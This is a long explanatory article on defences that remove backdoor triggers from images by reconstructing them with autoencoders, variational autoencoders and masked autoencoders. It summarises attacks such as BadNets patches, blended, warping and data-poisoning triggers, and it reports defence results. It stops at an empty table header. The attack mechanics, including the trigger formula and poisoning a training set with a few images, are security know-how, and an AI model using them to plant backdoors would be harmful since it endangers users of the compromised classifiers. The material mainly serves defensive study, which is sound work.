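# Removing image backdoor triggers by reconstructing the input: autoencoders, image translation and masked autoencoders

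## What is a backdoor trigger, and what should a reconstruction step do to it?

A backdoor, called a Trojan in older work, is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model. In an image classifier, which gives each picture one label from a fixed list, the backdoor is active only when a picture carries a trigger. The trigger is a pattern, patch or distortion that the attacker chose in advance. When it is present, the classifier returns a target label that the attacker also chose, regardless of what the picture shows.

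One family of defences leaves the classifier unchanged and alters its input images. A preprocessor, usually a neural network trained to reproduce or complete images, rebuilds each image before the classifier receives it, to remove or damage any trigger. The first such defence dates from 2017, the year researchers first demonstrated backdoors in neural networks.

### How a backdoor gets in

Training a large network takes a lot of data and computing power, so many users hand the job to a cloud provider or download a trained model. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) designed an attack that exploits this. In their setting, the user specifies the architecture, receives trained weights, and accepts them if the network is accurate enough on a private validation set. The attacker's network has to pass that check and still misbehave on images that contain the trigger. To train such a network,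 Gu and colleagues added a trigger to copies of some training images, changed the copies' labels, and trained on the copies together with the original images.

They first tried this on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. The backdoored network's error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor, and at most 0.09% of triggered images did not get the attacker's label. Validation could not reveal the backdoor because the validation set contained only clean images. Later they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. Their backdoored traffic-sign network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

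An attacker needs much less than full control of training. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added about 50 poisoned images to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000. Their attack succeeded more than 90% of the time and required no knowledge of the network or the other training images.

The defender's options depend on which of these attacks took place. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, separate attackers who run the training from those who only interfere with part of it. When the attacker runs the training, the defender is the final user, who holds a finished model and can act only when it is in use. Reconstruction defences suit this position. Test images arrive one at a time, and each needs a label immediately. The defender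 does not know the trigger or the target label, cannot tell which images carry a trigger, and may not know whether the classifier has a backdoor.

The methods in this family differ in the clean images they require and in how much access they need to the classifier. In Guo and colleagues' usage, a white-box defence can use the model's weights and activations, while a black-box defence has access only to inputs and outputs. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) adds a gray-box category for partial access, such as access to some of the parameters, a set of validation data or a substitute model.

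There is some reason to act on the image as well as the model. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of their digit networks that appeared only to recognise the trigger. In a separate test, they retrained the upper layers of a backdoored American traffic sign classifier on clean Swedish signs. The new classifier reached 74.9% accuracy on clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% when the old trigger was present, so ordinary retraining had not erased the backdoor. A preprocessor leaves any such trigger detectors in the model and aims to remove the pattern they respond to from the image.

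### The trigger as arithmetic

Most attacks insert the trigger with a simple blending formula, given here as in Do, Harikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering*:

x' = (1 − m) * x + m * p

Here x is the clean image, p is the trigger pattern, m is a mask with values between 0 and 1, and x' is the triggered image. All four have the same size, and multiplication is pixel by pixel. The original pixel stays where the mask is 0, the pattern replaces it where the mask is 1, and values in between mix the two.

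In a 32x32 image, the size used in CIFAR-10 (a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes), the trigger could be a white 3x3 square in one corner. The mask is then 1 at nine positions and 0 at the other 1,015. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a pixel of brightness 0.3 under the square becomes (1 − 1) * 0.3 + 1 * 1 = 1. A pixel of the same brightness elsewhere is unchanged, since (1 − 0) * 0.3 + 0 * 1 = 0.3. The attacker has altered less than 1% of the picture, which can be enough to make a classifier give the target label. In CIFAR-10 experiments with 3x3 triggers by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, an undefended classifier gave that label to 97.17% of the images carrying a BadNets-style patch.

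This square is a local patch, the simplest of the five kinds of trigger that matter for reconstruction defences. A blended trigger covers the whole image faintly. Chen and colleagues mix in a cartoon or random noise, giving every pixel the same low mask value, such as 0.2. A warping trigger adds no pattern but shifts the existing pixels along a fixed, smooth distortion. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses this kind, and people who inspected its images misjudged 28% of them, compared with less than 8% for each of four earlier trigger designs. A sample-specific trigger is a different pattern for each image and does not work on other images. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) produces these patterns with a generator network. An out-of-distribution trigger is a whole image of a kind the classifier was never meant to receive, such as the printed "4" that *Neural Trojans*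 (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) used against a classifier of handwritten digits.

Unlike a patched, blended or warped image, a printed digit used in place of a handwritten one has no clean original to restore. Liu, Xie and Srivastava therefore aimed to stop such an image from setting off the backdoor.

The kinds also overlap, since a sample-specific trigger may be a visible scribble or a faint change spread over the whole picture. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, therefore classify attacks along several axes, including the trigger's form and its dependence on the individual image. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) defines a trigger more broadly, as any function that turns one image into another. This definition covers warping, which is awkward to describe with a mask and a pattern. The paper also assumes that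 triggers are robust, meaning that the model still predicts the target label after most small disturbances of a triggered image. If that holds, a preprocessor has to do more than add a little noise.

### Two conditions and three measurements

Do and colleagues set two conditions for a good preprocessor F. If the input x is clean, F(x) should look similar to x and keep its label. If the input is a triggered image x', F(x') should be close to the clean original x and have the same label as x. Destroying the trigger is not enough to meet the second condition, because the output must also be close to the clean original.

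Both conditions are necessary. A preprocessor that returns every image unchanged meets the first condition perfectly but leaves any trigger in place, while one that paints every image grey removes all triggers along with everything else. Since the defender cannot tell which images are clean, a preprocessor that treats every input has to satisfy both conditions with the same operation.

Researchers check the conditions with three percentages, all measured after the preprocessor has done its work:

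- Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of trigger-free images that the classifier labels correctly.
- Recovered accuracy (BA) is the share of triggered images that get their true label.
- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that get the target label.

Papers use different names for BA and ASR. Do and colleagues call them "recovery accuracy" and "Trojan accuracy", while Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) call BA "poison accuracy" in *SemPurify*.

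It is tempting to treat BA as the mirror image of ASR, but a classifier with more than two labels has many ways to be wrong. Suppose that 100 triggered images, none of which truly belongs to the target class, go through a ten-class classifier with and without a preprocessor:

| Label returned | Without preprocessor | With preprocessor |
|---|---|---|
| Target label | 99 | 5 |
| True label | 1 | 50 |
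| Some other wrong label | 0 | 45 |

ASR has fallen from 99% to 5%, so the attacker has lost control of almost every image. But BA is only 50%, so the user still gets a wrong answer half the time. For example, if the classifier now labels a stop sign as a warning sign instead of the speed-limit sign the attacker wanted, a car that relies on the label still does not stop.

Real defences produce results like this. Yu and colleagues tested ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image and pads the border, against a blended trigger on CIFAR-10. ASR dropped to 0.56%, but BA reached only 36.85%, so roughly 63% of the triggered images received a label that was neither the attacker's nor the right one. Clean accuracy also fell, from 87.96% to 59.14%, which suggests that the transformation damaged the images themselves as well as the trigger.

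Papers differ in whether they include images of the target class when measuring ASR, which affects comparisons between them. Guo and colleagues exclude these images because a classifier may label a dog "dog" without any influence from the trigger. Yu and colleagues report an ASR of 100% and a BA of 10% for an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. These can add up to more than 100% only if a tenth of the test images already belonged to the target class, so a BA of 10% in that table corresponds to no recovery.

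### Four networks and two strategies

The preprocessors in this literature use four kinds of network. One is the autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called the code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Training reduces the reconstruction error, the difference between the image and its rebuilt version, over a large set of examples. Because the code is short, the network cannot copy its input and has to rely on regularities in its training images.

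A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes each image as a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code, and the decoder reconstructs the image from a random sample. Training adds a penalty that grows as this distribution departs from a standard normal distribution, which is the same for all images. Encoding details about a particular image increases the penalty, so the network keeps mainly the details that reduce reconstruction error enough to offset the increase.

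In a generative adversarial network (GAN), two networks train against each other. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Backdoor defences have used GANs for inpainting, which means filling a removed region of an image with plausible content.

A masked autoencoder (MAE) also fills gaps, but it learns to do so from images that are mostly hidden. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, masking about 75% of each image. The usual configuration divides a 224x224 image into 196 patches of 16x16 pixels and hides 147 of them at random. The encoder processes only the 49 visible patches. A smaller decoder then receives the encoded patches, along with a placeholder for each missing one, and predicts the missing pixels. The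 training error counts only the hidden patches, so reproducing the visible ones does not reduce it (*Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision*, 2025).

Defenders use these networks in two ways. In the first, the preprocessor rebuilds the whole image, as an autoencoder or VAE does. The defender does not have to know where the trigger is, or whether it has a location at all, which helps against blended and warping triggers. The drawback is that every pixel of every clean image also passes through the reconstruction. In *Mask and Restore*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023) describe the same difficulty with simple whole-image operations such as blurring, where a stronger operation is more likely to disable the trigger but also more likely to ruin the content.

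The second strategy is to find the region that contains the trigger, remove it, and use a GAN or a masked autoencoder to fill the gap. This leaves most of the image unchanged, but the trigger can be hard to find. One common test is to cover a region and see whether the predicted label changes, but covering part of the real object can change the label too. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy therefore exclude large regions, which are more likely to be the object or the background than a trigger.

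This kind of search has little to find when the trigger covers the entire image, so Sun and colleagues restrict their method to local triggers. A failed search can also be hard to notice from the output images. Yu and colleagues point out that when a local repair misses the trigger, the output remains very similar to the input, so it scores well on measures of image quality even though the trigger is still there.

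## How did the first autoencoder defence work, and what did it show?

The oldest of these preprocessors rebuilds the whole image with a plain autoencoder. Liu and colleagues proposed it in 2017 as one of three defences against an attack they had designed. They tested it on one dataset and one kind of trigger.

### A classifier from an untrusted vendor

Liu and colleagues take their setting from the hardware industry. A company designing a larger system buys a trained neural network from a vendor as a finished component, in software or built into a chip, and the vendor has hidden a backdoor in the weights. In their example, the network identifies faces for an access control system, and the vendor has trained it to recognise a spy as someone with permission to enter. The buyer tests the network on photographs of the system's intended users, who don't include the spy, so it passes.

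The spy's face is an out-of-distribution trigger. Liu and colleagues reason that a trigger drawn from the images the network is meant to classify would appear in the buyer's tests and lower the network's accuracy on ordinary images.

They ran the experiments on MNIST, a standard set of 28x28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. The classifier had 784 input neurons (one per pixel), a hidden layer of 300 neurons and 10 output neurons (one per digit). The trigger was a printed "4", and they gathered 1,016 images of it in different fonts. They trained ten backdoored classifiers, each with a different target label, on 60,000 handwritten digits and 864 printed fours. An eleventh classifier had no backdoor and served as a reference.

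The ten backdoored classifiers gave the target label to 99.2% of the printed fours. Liu and colleagues call this share the Trojan activation rate, which corresponds to ASR. On handwritten digits, the backdoored classifiers averaged 97.77% accuracy, compared with 97.97% for the reference classifier.

### The autoencoder

The autoencoder in front of the classifier has as many outputs as inputs and three hidden layers, which form a bottleneck. The middle layer applies the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), which keeps each number in it between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the mean squared error:

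E = (1/2n) * Σ ‖f(x_i) − x_i‖²

Here x_i is one of n training images, f(x_i) is its reconstruction, and ‖f(x_i) − x_i‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two over all 784 pixels. A pixel that should be 0.9 but comes out as 0.7 adds 0.2² = 0.04 to that sum.

Liu and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the 60,000 handwritten digits and no printed ones. The formula uses neither labels nor the classifier, so this is a black-box defence that needs only unlabelled clean images. That suited their setting, since a vendor may lock the weights or hard-code them into the chip, and a buyer may have no labels except those the classifier supplies.

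They expected the autoencoder to reproduce a handwritten digit almost unchanged, so that it kept its label, but to distort a printed four so much that the classifier would no longer recognise it as the trigger. A survey of data poisoning, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), gives a similar explanation, that the reconstruction is imperfect and the autoencoder is not especially sensitive to the trigger. The reconstructed images fit this account, since the handwriting looked much like the originals, while some of the printed fours were so distorted that a person could not tell which digit they showed.

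### The results

Liu and colleagues tested the defence on 10,000 handwritten digits and all 1,016 printed fours. The printed fours included the 864 they had used to plant the backdoors, though the autoencoder had seen none of them. With the autoencoder in place, 90.2% of the triggers no longer worked.

A completely successful defence would produce this rate of about one in ten, so it doesn't necessarily mean the defence failed a tenth of the time. Suppose a classifier with no backdoor reads one of the distorted fours as a "9". That reading counts as an activation if the target label is "9", and as a failed attack for the other nine target labels. Any reading matches exactly one of the ten labels, so ten classifiers that behaved exactly like the reference, one for each target label, would average 10%.

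A more informative figure is that, with the autoencoder in place, the backdoored classifiers gave the same label as the reference for 96.8% of printed fours.

The defence reduced accuracy on handwritten digits. The reference classifier lost 1.00 percentage point, falling to 96.97%, and the backdoored classifiers lost 2.36 points on average, falling to 95.41%. The backdoored classifiers' error rate therefore roughly doubled, from 2.23% to 4.59%. Liu and colleagues do not explain why these classifiers lost more accuracy.

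Their other two defences require more from the buyer. Retraining the classifier on 12,000 digits reduced the activation rate to 5.9% and lowered accuracy by about 2 points, but the buyer needs labels for those digits and must be able to change the classifier's weights. Anomaly detection uses ten decision trees, one per digit, and rejects an image if none of them accepts it. It caught 99.8% of the printed fours but also rejected 12.2% of the handwritten digits.

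### An unusually easy trigger

The choice of trigger favoured the autoencoder, because a network trained only on handwriting was likely to reconstruct printed characters poorly. A printed four also has no clean original to restore, so a preprocessor could pass this part of the test by ruining every unfamiliar image.

Most attacks put a small or faint pattern on a familiar image, as Gu and colleagues did with bright pixels on MNIST digits. An autoencoder then has to reproduce the digit without the pattern, and the overall reconstruction error is a poor measure of whether it has done so. Losing a single bright pixel adds at most 1 to the squared error, while an error of 0.1 at every pixel, which would hardly change how the digit looks, adds 784 * 0.1² = 7.84.

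However, this defence may work more easily on MNIST than on photographs. Gu and colleagues put their triggers in the bottom right corner after checking that it is always dark in clean images. An autoencoder trained on those clean images never has to reproduce anything there, so it may learn to output a black corner whatever the input contains. In a photograph, any corner can be bright or dark, so the network has to use the input to reconstruct it.

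Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, a paper on detecting backdoors by working out what their triggers look like, criticised the three 2017 defences on other grounds. These were the defences' complexity, the amount of computation they needed, and that Liu and colleagues had tested only on MNIST. The objections about complexity and computation seem weak for the autoencoder, a small network that runs once per image, but the limited testing turned out to be important.

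### The retest on five attacks

In 2022, Do and colleagues published a much broader test. They trained an autoencoder on unlabelled clean images with reconstruction error as the only objective, as in the 2017 defence, and called the method Input Processing (IP). They used between 7,000 and 13,904 training images, depending on the dataset, and their own convolutional architectures, so they tested the 2017 training method but not the original network.

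They used four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities, which they sorted into eight classes by makeup, smile and open mouth). Each classifier had one of five backdoors:

- BadNet+ uses 20 different patches, each 5x5 pixels (8x8 on CelebA), at random positions.
- Noise-BI+ blends random noise into the whole image at 10% strength.
- Image-BI+ does the same with one of five real pictures, chosen because classifiers learned them well as triggers. Colourful, repetitive pictures, such as one of candies, tended to work best.
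- The input-aware attack uses sample-specific triggers.
- WaNet warps the image.

Without a defence, every attack had an ASR of at least 98.7%. With IP in place, Do and colleagues measured the following ASRs, in percent:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet+ (patches) | 1.29 | 2.74 | 0.00 | 9.98 |
| Noise-BI+ (blended noise) | 3.69 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 25.57 |
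| Image-BI+ (blended pictures) | 1.81 | 35.85 | 52.61 | 73.63 |
| Input-aware (sample-specific) | 1.14 | 20.48 | 2.06 | 15.09 |
| WaNet (warping) | 1.66 | 34.85 | 62.33 | 76.49 |

Small patches on familiar images, which the 2017 experiment had not covered, were among the easiest triggers to disable. Even the 9.98% on CelebA may overstate how often the trigger still works, because the classifier correctly labels only 79% of clean CelebA images and some of its ordinary mistakes are the target label.

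Blended pictures and warping were much harder to stop on the three datasets of photographs, probably because these triggers resemble ordinary image content. A picture of candies has edges and areas of colour like any other photograph, and a slightly warped traffic sign still looks like a traffic sign. An autoencoder that can reproduce photographs can probably reproduce these too. Random noise lacks these regularities, and IP almost eliminated it on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

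On MNIST, by contrast, no attack kept an ASR above 4%. If Liu and colleagues had also tried patches, blends and warping in 2017, their autoencoder might well have passed every test, leaving its weaknesses hidden until someone tried photographs. The use of MNIST is therefore a more serious problem than the choice of a printed four as the trigger.

There was also some damage to the MNIST digits that the low ASRs don't measure. Against blended noise, BA was about 88%, 10.92 points below the classifier's original clean accuracy. Roughly one noisy digit in twelve therefore got a wrong label other than the attacker's target. Where the trigger survived, BA was far lower, at about 62% for blended pictures on CIFAR-10 and 38% for warped traffic signs.

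### What reconstruction error leaves out

Do and colleagues ran IP to find out whether reconstruction error is enough on its own. They compared it with Input Filtering (IF), which adds a second term to the training objective:

−log p(y | f(x))

Here p(y | f(x)) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the true label y when given the reconstruction f(x). The term is about 0.1 when this probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training therefore favours reconstructions that look like the original and that the classifier labels correctly.

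The extra term made the defence much more effective against warping, cutting ASR from 34.85% to 4.82% on CIFAR-10, from 62.33% to 9.83% on GTSRB and from 76.49% to 15.21% on CelebA. The results on clean traffic signs may help explain why. The classifier with the warping backdoor lost 10.73 points of clean accuracy with IP but only 0.08 with IF. Plain reconstruction apparently disturbed this classifier even without a trigger, perhaps because slightly blurred signs resemble warped ones.

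IF did about as well as IP against blended pictures, with an ASR of 37.48% on CIFAR-10 and 52.27% on GTSRB. Do and colleagues' variational filter lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 10.52%. IF is also less practical than the 2017 defence because training it requires labelled images and gradients from the classifier.

The good results on patches may not hold for other autoencoders either. In *TrojanZoo*, a platform for comparing backdoor attacks and defences, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested an autoencoder preprocessor called Manifold-Projection. It assumes that a triggered image is so similar to its clean original that the autoencoder maps both to nearly the same output. This is almost the reverse of the 2017 defence by Liu and colleagues, which relied on the triggered image being unlike the training data.

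This preprocessor lowered the ASR of a BadNets patch by only 6.0 points, from 93.3%, whereas patches mostly failed in the retest by Do and colleagues. It did better against TrojanNN, an attack that designs its pattern to strongly activate particular neurons (down 37.4 points from 99.9%), and against a trigger that imitates a reflection (down 78.6 points from 99.8%).

The two experiments used different triggers and different autoencoders, so the cause is hard to isolate. One possible cause is how faithfully the autoencoder copies its input. Do and colleagues tried a version of their variational filter with direct connections from the encoder to the decoder, which let image details bypass the narrow code. On CIFAR-10, this version barely reduced clean accuracy, but the BadNet+ patches still worked 100% of the time.

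## Why would a reconstruction drop the trigger and keep the object?

The usual explanation is that the preprocessor has learned only from clean images, and its code can hold only part of what an image contains. A trigger is unlike the content of clean images, so the network keeps the object and loses the trigger.

This argument fits the 2022 retest's results for patches, but not for blended pictures or warping. Each of its steps is only partly true. In the same paper, Do and colleagues proposed Variational Input Filtering (VIF), which limits the information in the code directly instead of relying on the network's shape.

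### What training on clean images rules out

Training on clean images teaches the network to reproduce clean images. It does not directly constrain how the network reproduces other images, including those with a trigger, because they never enter the loss. Even if they did, a 3x3 trigger patch covers only 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, so dropping it would barely change the loss.

The network's handling of a trigger is therefore a side effect of how it generalises. In the related field of anomaly detection, engineers train an autoencoder on normal data and treat a large reconstruction error as a sign of something unusual. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that an autoencoder can also reproduce inputs that are nothing like its training data.

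In the simplest case, each image has two pixels that share the same brightness, between 0.2 and 0.8. A linear autoencoder needs only that one number to reproduce every training image perfectly, but it will also perfectly reproduce two pixels of brightness 500. Bouman and Heskes proved that every fully trained linear autoencoder perfectly reproduces some inputs arbitrarily far from the training data. Networks with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero and leave positive values unchanged, can do the same beyond the edge of the data, where no more units switch between zero and positive output.

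They also trained a convolutional autoencoder on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7, with a code of two numbers. They searched the possible codes and found an image that resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. The effect depended on the choice of digits and on the random starting weights, and it sometimes disappeared from one round of training to the next.

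This result disproves the idea that an autoencoder can only output images like those it was trained on. It is weaker evidence that real triggers survive reconstruction, because Bouman and Heskes searched for inputs that an already trained autoencoder would reconstruct well, whereas a backdoor attacker usually fixes the trigger before the defender trains the autoencoder.

A trigger might still get through without any search if it combines familiar parts. Suppose clean two-pixel images have either the left or the right pixel lit, but never both. A linear network that reproduces both kinds must also reproduce an image with both pixels lit, because that image is the sum of the other two. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure join blindness. According to the paper, a network trained on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s can reproduce a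 1 almost unchanged because the strokes of those digits are nearly enough to build it. The same network reproduces an 8 with a large error.

They also describe the opposite failure, in which a network with too little capacity tends to keep what all its training images share and discard the features particular to one group. This is worse for a preprocessor, because the classifier relies on those features to tell classes apart.

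### How much room the code has

Do and colleagues tested four versions of their variational filter on CIFAR-10, labelled A to D by how accurately they reproduced images. The table shows their results against the BadNet+ patches. The code lengths are derived from the layers of the corresponding plain autoencoders.

| Filter | Numbers in the code | Clean accuracy lost (points) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
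| A | 256 | 40.02 | 5.96 |
| B | 2,048 | 9.23 | 2.74 |
| C | 8,192 | 7.70 | 2.52 |
| D | 8,192, plus direct connections from encoder to decoder | 0.27 | 100.0 |

The two ends of the table match the theory. Filter A blurs the object so badly that the classifier loses 40 points of clean accuracy, while filter D copies everything, including the patch.

The middle is more surprising. A 32x32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the code in C is longer than that. It could in principle hold a perfect copy of the image, yet the patches rarely worked. The variational penalty can't be the whole reason, since the plain autoencoder in the retest also cut the ASR of these patches to 2.74%, apparently with the same layers as C. This may be partly because C shrinks the image twice and then enlarges it by interpolation, which smooths out abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The BadNet+ patches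 consist of random pixel values, so they contain many such changes.

Do and colleagues also found that a trigger didn't have to be removed completely. In the output images, their filters had mostly blurred the patches and sample-specific triggers, which was enough to stop them from working.

### How different a trigger is from clean content

In *REFINE*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) argue that a preprocessor cannot cleanly separate the trigger from the object because it has no information about which features belong to the backdoor. They applied two preprocessors, ShrinkPad and one that used a masked autoencoder, to CIFAR-10 images with a BadNets patch. As they gradually increased the strength of each, ASR fell, but so did clean accuracy.

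They support this with a theorem:

average ‖C(x) − C(x̃)‖ ≤ 2α√K * W(μ, μ̃)

Here x is an image, x̃ is the preprocessor's version of it, and C gives the classifier's probabilities for its K classes. The factor α depends on the preprocessor. W is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of the classifier's internal features before and after preprocessing, which is the least average distance the features must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the features of triggered images barely move, the predictions barely change, and the classifier still outputs the attacker's target label.

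Chen and colleagues think this explains the trade-off, because existing preprocessors are designed to leave features unchanged. But the inequality allows an ideal preprocessor that moves the features of triggered images far and those of clean images hardly at all. The evidence that the trade-off is unavoidable therefore comes only from the experiments, which cover one attack on one dataset.

The difference between trigger and clean content also varies by attack. Judging by the retest, it is large for random noise but small for blended pictures.

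### The three terms of VIF

VIF is a variational autoencoder with the classifier attached during training. For an image x with true label y, it minimises

L = −log p(y | f(x)) + λ₁ ‖f(x) − x‖ + λ₂ D(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the classification loss from the Input Filtering (IF) method in the retest, and the second is reconstruction error. The third is the variational penalty, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ were 1.0 and 0.003 in the main experiments.

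For each number in the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives a random draw z from that normal distribution. The prior p(z) is a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The penalty for one number is

½ * (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

Passing precise information to the decoder increases the penalty. If μ = 0 and σ = 1, the penalty is zero, but the decoder receives pure noise, which contains no information about the image. If μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the decoder receives a value close to 2, and the penalty is ½ * (4 + 0.01 − 1 + 4.61), or about 3.8.

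An identity connects this penalty to the information in the code. Let q(z) be the distribution of codes over all images together. Then

log [q(z | x) / p(z)] = log [q(z | x) / q(z)] + log [q(z) / p(z)]

because q(z) cancels on the right. Averaging both sides over images and their codes gives

average D(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) = I(x, z) + D(q(z) ‖ p(z))

I(x, z), the mutual information between image and code, measures how much the code reveals about which image produced it. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) contains a line-by-line proof of the equation. Neither term on the right can be negative, so the average penalty is an upper limit on the mutual information. The decoder receives only z, so its output cannot contain more information about the image than z does.

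This also explains why filter D failed, since its direct connections bypass z. Do and colleagues found that D's penalty was almost zero and that changing λ₂ did not affect the attack success rate.

The identity does not show that the trigger will be dropped, for two reasons. It limits how much information gets through, but not which information. It also averages over the clean training images, so nothing in training limits how much information the code holds about a triggered image. Do and colleagues say the penalty discards noisy information such as triggers, which is a reasonable expectation but does not follow from the mathematics.

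The other two terms influence which information survives. Reconstruction error favours large areas of colour and brightness. Used alone, it could let the filter drop the small details that decide the class, such as the digit that distinguishes a 30 sign from an 80 sign, since these may cover little more of the image than a trigger does. The classification loss penalises losing such details but does not reward keeping a pattern that never appears in the training images. It also steers the filter away from outputs that look right but still activate the backdoor, which is probably why it helped so much against warping in the retest.

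*PuVAE* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2019) had already combined these three terms to defend against adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker alters slightly to fool a classifier with no backdoor. PuVAE reconstructs an image once for each possible class and keeps the version closest to the input. Its classification loss comes from a separate classifier. On MNIST, when the KL penalty had a large weight, the network produced a typical image of whichever class the researchers specified, even if the input was a different digit. When the reconstruction term dominated, some outputs were strangely shaped.

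PuVAE also did much better on digits than on photographs. Accuracy on attacked images was 81% to 93% on MNIST but 31% to 37% on CIFAR-10, where the classifiers scored at least 80% without an attack.

### VIF against the five attacks

Do and colleagues tested VIF on the same four datasets and five attacks as the retest. Each cell below gives ASR and then BA, in percent. BA is the classifier's original clean accuracy minus the reported loss.

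| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet+ (patches) | 2.4 / 95.8 | 2.5 / 83.6 | 0.0 / 95.9 | 9.3 / 74.7 |
| Noise-BI+ (blended noise) | 0.0 / 98.7 | 1.2 / 87.5 | 0.0 / 98.3 | 11.5 / 74.2 |
| Image-BI+ (blended pictures) | 0.1 / 99.0 | 10.5 / 78.6 | 12.1 / 82.8 | 14.3 / 73.2 |
| Input-aware (sample-specific) | 1.3 / 97.5 | 3.1 / 82.2 | 0.0 / 97.1 | 11.6 / 71.9 |
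| WaNet (warping) | 0.5 / 99.0 | 4.0 / 83.6 | 3.7 / 95.3 | 8.3 / 74.0 |

Clean accuracy after filtering stayed above 99% on MNIST and above 98.6% on GTSRB, so the trade-off that Chen and colleagues observed with ShrinkPad hardly appears on these two datasets. Clean accuracy fell by 6 to 8 points on CIFAR-10, to 86.3% to 88.1%, and by 3 to 5 points on CelebA, to 74.2% to 75.3%.

The losses of VIF and IF differ only in the KL penalty, so comparing the two methods shows the penalty's effect. It helped most against blended pictures. The improvement on CIFAR-10 was similar to those on GTSRB, where ASR fell from 52.27% to 12.12%, and CelebA, where it fell from 59.39% to 14.32%. Even with the penalty, blended pictures had the highest ASR of the five attacks on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the penalty also cut the ASR of sample-specific triggers from 16.35% to 3.07%.

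On MNIST, VIF improved BA instead. IF had already stopped blended noise from producing the target label, but only about 86% of the noisy digits got their true label. VIF raised this to almost 99%, presumably because it removed more of the noise.

The penalty made results worse where IF already worked well. On CIFAR-10 it lowered BA from 87.0% to 83.6% for patches, from 90.1% to 87.5% for blended noise and from 87.5% to 83.6% for warping. Those triggers were already mostly harmless, so further compression mainly removed more of the object.

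The value of λ₂ controls this balance. With a small λ₂, VIF kept both the object and the sample-specific triggers on CIFAR-10, so clean accuracy and ASR were both high. Do and colleagues chose 0.003 because it gave the best BA. A real defender has no triggered images to measure BA on, so they could not choose λ₂ this way. The same value did work reasonably well for all five attacks, which is somewhat reassuring.

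### Variational and plain autoencoders at equal image quality

VIF removed more triggers than IF on photographs but also lost more clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. A plain autoencoder that blurred images to the same degree might have done just as well. Testing whether the variational penalty itself helps requires comparing the two at the same image quality.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, but for unlearnable examples, which are training images with faint added patterns and correct labels. A classifier trained on them learns the patterns instead of the objects and then does badly on ordinary images. Unlike a backdoor attack, this kind of poisoning uses no trigger at test time and has no target label.

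They trained VAEs on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, trained a new classifier on the reconstructions, and measured its accuracy on clean test images. Without any defence, accuracy was below 23% for each of the three poisons in the comparison, compared with 94.57% after training on clean data. Tightening the limit on the KL penalty first raised accuracy, as the added patterns disappeared, and then lowered it, as useful features disappeared too.

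Yu and colleagues compared VAEs with plain autoencoders of varying width, matching them by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of how closely an image matches its original. At similar ratios, the VAE gave better results on LSP, a poison that adds smooth coloured blocks, and on REM, which adds noise designed to withstand a common defence. The two networks were about equal on EM, an earlier kind of noise.

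Their explanation concerns patterns that separate the classes sharply. Suppose a feature has a different average in each of two classes, and let r be half the distance between the averages divided by the spread within a class. After rescaling the feature to mean 0 and variance 1, its KL divergence from a standard normal distribution lies between ½ ln(1 + r²) − ln 2 and ½ ln(1 + r²). This is at most 0.35 for r = 1 and at least 1.6 for r = 10. A tight limit on this divergence therefore distorts a feature more when r is large, as it is for strong poisons.

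This may not carry over to backdoors. The VAE in this study trained on the poisoned images, so the added patterns were part of the distribution it had to compress, whereas VIF trains on clean images and receives triggered ones only later. Genuine features that separate the classes well also have a large r, and a tight limit would distort them too. The study gives some reason to prefer a VAE, but none of the experiments described here shows the same advantage against triggers at matched image quality.

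### Large triggers and shifting labels

Most of these tests used small or faint triggers. Do and colleagues also tested larger BadNet+ patches and stronger blended noise on CIFAR-10. The last column of the table below shows how far BA fell below the classifier's original clean accuracy.

| Trigger | ASR with IF (%) | ASR with VIF (%) | BA shortfall with VIF (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
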